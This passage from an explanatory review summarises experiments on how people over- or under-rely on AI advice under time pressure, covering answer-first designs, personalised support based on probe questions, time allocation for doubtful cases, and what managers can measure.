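The third experiment, with 86 participants, came closest to an answer-first design. In one block, people answered alone and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. In another, they saw the AI's answer with the faces. The table shows errors as a share of all decisions.

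| Error | Advice shown with the faces | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Followed wrong advice | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | Not applicable | 1.92% |

On these figures, showing advice only after a disagreement reduced both overreliance and underreliance, which doesn't match the researchers' overall conclusion. Their claim about underreliance is based partly on how often people accepted the advice they saw. But in the delayed block, people saw advice only when they already disagreed with it, so they were bound to accept it less often.

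Whether overreliance dropped also depends on how it is defined. The older definition would count the last row as overreliance too. By that definition, people ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 2.82% of decisions when the advice was delayed, compared with 2.12% when it appeared with the faces. Those are about 38% and 28% of the pairs the AI got wrong. Accuracy on those pairs was significantly lower in the delayed block. It was higher on pairs the AI got right, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

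This design might suit people in a hurry, because only about 15% of decisions led to a disagreement and needed a second look. But they would still have to judge every case themselves first, and Kokje and colleagues did not test the design under a deadline.

### People who overrely and people who don't

Having people answer before they see the AI's advice might prevent more errors per minute if only some people had to do it. To explore this, Swaroop and colleagues split their participants in half by how often they had followed wrong or inferior advice. Under time pressure, the half that overrelied less did better than both the AI alone and people without AI. The other half did better than people without AI, but not significantly better than the AI alone.

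The tendency was fairly stable within a session. In the experiment with separate timed and untimed groups, people's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted which half they would belong to in the last ten. In the alternating experiment, behaviour in an untimed first block did not predict behaviour in the later blocks, two of which had timers. How much someone relies on AI without a time limit may therefore not predict how much they rely on it under a deadline, though this result comes from only 41 people. A single session also can't show whether the tendency lasts from one day or task to the next.

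To see who benefited from answering first, the researchers looked at the timed participants who saw a mixture of advice-first, answer-first and unaided puzzles:

- **Overreliers:** On hard puzzles, answering first slowed them down but raised their accuracy from 55% to 70%. On easy puzzles, they were about as accurate either way and faster when they saw the advice first.
- **Everyone else:** On hard puzzles, seeing the advice first made them faster without lowering their accuracy. On easy puzzles, the order made little difference.

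This analysis was exploratory, with only about 23 people in each half, so the 15-point gain needs a larger test.

### Adapting the advice to the person

The same group ran that larger test in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025), again using the alien puzzles, with timers for everyone. To identify overreliers quickly, they included "probe questions" with deliberately wrong advice. In a first experiment with 147 people, two easy probes were enough to place 92% of participants in the correct half by overreliance rate. That figure may be too high, because the rate being predicted seems to have included the probes themselves.

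In the second experiment, 526 people answered two probes, which took about six minutes, and then received one of four kinds of support. The personalised version showed overreliers the recommendation first when the AI was "certain" and withheld it when the AI was "uncertain". Everyone else usually saw the recommendation first, but on easy puzzles where the AI was certain, they had to answer before seeing it. A mismatched version gave overreliers the support designed for everyone else, and vice versa. A third version always showed the recommendation first, and a fourth varied the support at random.

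The table shows how far people scored above or below the AI, and their average time per alien.

| Support | Overreliers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +0.03, 33 seconds | +0.05, 51 seconds |
| Mismatched | −0.03, 38 seconds | +0.08, 40 seconds |
| Always advice-first | −0.03, 31 seconds | +0.09, 44 seconds |
| Random | −0.10, 39 seconds | +0.09, 49 seconds |

Overreliers were significantly more accurate with personalised support than with any of the alternatives. Personalised support did not make the other participants more accurate, and it slowed them down compared with mismatched or advice-first support. Across all participants, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions of support (p = 0.11).

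The gain for overreliers depended on information a real system would not have. The researchers labelled the AI "uncertain" exactly when its recommendation was wrong, so the personalised version hid every wrong recommendation from overreliers and showed them all the others. A real AI is sometimes confident when it is wrong and unsure when it is right, so the gain would probably be smaller in practice.

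The support may also not have needed to be personal. In the mismatched version, the other half got the overreliers' support, and they were faster and no less accurate than with their own. Giving everyone the overreliers' support might therefore have worked at least as well, without any probes.

Early habits may have been part of the problem. In the first experiment, everyone had ten minutes of mixed support, and the less reliant half apparently learned to check the AI's answers. They later followed wrong recommendations 22% of the time. In the second experiment, where personalised support began sooner, the figure was 41%. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that new users need practice with both good and bad advice before a system filters it for them.

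A more elaborate system has had better results. It uses a person's estimated skill, how much they enjoy effortful thinking and the AI's confidence to decide whether to give a full recommendation, a partial explanation or no answer. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people chose exercise plans for fictitious patients. Harvard's engineering school reports that those using a version of the system trained for accuracy made better decisions than those given fixed advice. The school's account doesn't mention time pressure, so it is unclear whether the system would also help people facing a deadline.

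### More time for doubtful cases

A manager who can't give people more time overall could still divide it differently among decisions. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) first tested whether extra seconds help people reject wrong advice. Their 47 participants saw an AI's prediction of whether a student would pass a course, then made their own. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, depending on the block, and could not move on early. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers replaced the AI's correct prediction with a wrong one.

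People rejected these planted errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases, where the AI was right about three-quarters of the time, they disagreed with it about 10% of the time regardless of the time limit. Extra time therefore seems to have helped people tell wrong advice from right advice without making them more suspicious of the AI in general. But each person saw only two planted errors at each time limit, and the estimated increase in how often people rejected them, about one percentage point per extra second, could plausibly be as low as 0.1 points.

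The researchers then worked out how to divide a fixed amount of time. Their rule gives every case the AI is confident about the shortest acceptable time and shares the rest among the doubtful cases:

(share of doubtful cases × longer time) + (share of confident cases × shorter time) = average time available per case

If 30 of 100 cases are doubtful, spending 25 seconds on each of them and 10 seconds on each of the others averages 14.5 seconds per case. This split is best only if more time improves decisions on the doubtful cases but not on the others.

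In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues compared this rule with giving every case the same time and with giving extra time to randomly chosen cases. Overall accuracy was about the same under all the policies. The rule helped people reject wrong predictions made with low confidence when they also saw the AI's confidence level. Seeing the confidence level may have made them more careful even without the extra time. The rule also leaves the least time for catching mistakes the AI makes with high confidence, so it could do harm where the AI's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

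A later study, *Adjust for Trust* (2025), adjusted the timing to the user instead of the case. It reports that forced pauses, based on how much a person trusted the AI at that moment, reduced overreliance.

### Helping people stay calm

If pressure harms people's judgement by making them anxious, calming them might help. Two possible remedies are emotion regulation, such as learning to see nerves as excitement, and distraction, which gives people something else to think about. Both come from settings such as sport and exams, not from experiments with AI advice. Distraction seems a poor fit because it is meant to protect automatic skills and would take attention away from judging the advice.

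The alien-medicine follow-up also gives some reason to doubt that anxiety is the main problem. Overreliers reported less pressure than other people in the first experiment, and less effort in both. But copying the AI makes a task easier, so they may have felt less pressure because they overrelied.

### What to measure before changing a deadline, pay or an interface

Someone who introduces a deadline or a penalty needs to know how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, before and after the change. Neither accuracy nor agreement with the AI is enough to show this. In the invented example below, a team disagrees with its AI on 200 cases, and the AI is right on 100 of them and the team on the other 100.

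| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50% | 60% |
| After, if people defer more | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 70% | 60% |
| After, if people judge advice worse | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% | 50% |

A manager who tracks only accuracy would miss the first change, in which people follow 50% more wrong recommendations, and one who tracks only agreement would miss the second. Accuracy can also hold steady or rise while people's judgement declines, if the AI improves or the cases get easier.

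To calculate these rates, an organisation has to record the first answer, the advice, the final answer and, eventually, the right answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can't be measured in cases where the first answer matches the advice. Managers should still count these cases separately, because the face-matching study shows how much mistakes shared by the person and the AI can matter. They should also record the time spent on each case, to see how much time any improvement takes.

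Asking for a first answer on every case would slow everyone down, so an organisation could ask for one on a random sample. The sample would have to be large, because with an AI and users like those in the face-matching study, only about 6 in 100 cases would involve a right first answer and wrong advice. Collecting 100 of these would take about 1,800 cases. Even then, a before-and-after difference of less than about 14 percentage points could be due to chance.

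Probe questions are quicker, and they also work in systems that show the AI's advice first. They should use cases that have already been settled, so that the planted advice can't harm anyone. However, professionals may recognise that a case is a test and behave differently.

Comparing teams with and without the new deadline over the same period is better than switching one team back and forth, because people can keep hurrying after the deadline is removed. If pay changes too, it should change at a different time or for different teams, so that the effects of the two changes can be separated.

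The experiments offer some guidance on what to try first:

- **Deadlines:** A limit for a whole batch is better than a limit on every case, because people can then spend longer on the doubtful ones.
- **Pay:** A small reward for accuracy, with quick feedback, has better support than a larger penalty. Any accuracy target should be within reach.
- **Interfaces:** Showing advice first makes sense when time is short and the AI is clearly better than hurried people working alone. Where wrong advice could do serious harm, people could answer first on hard cases only.
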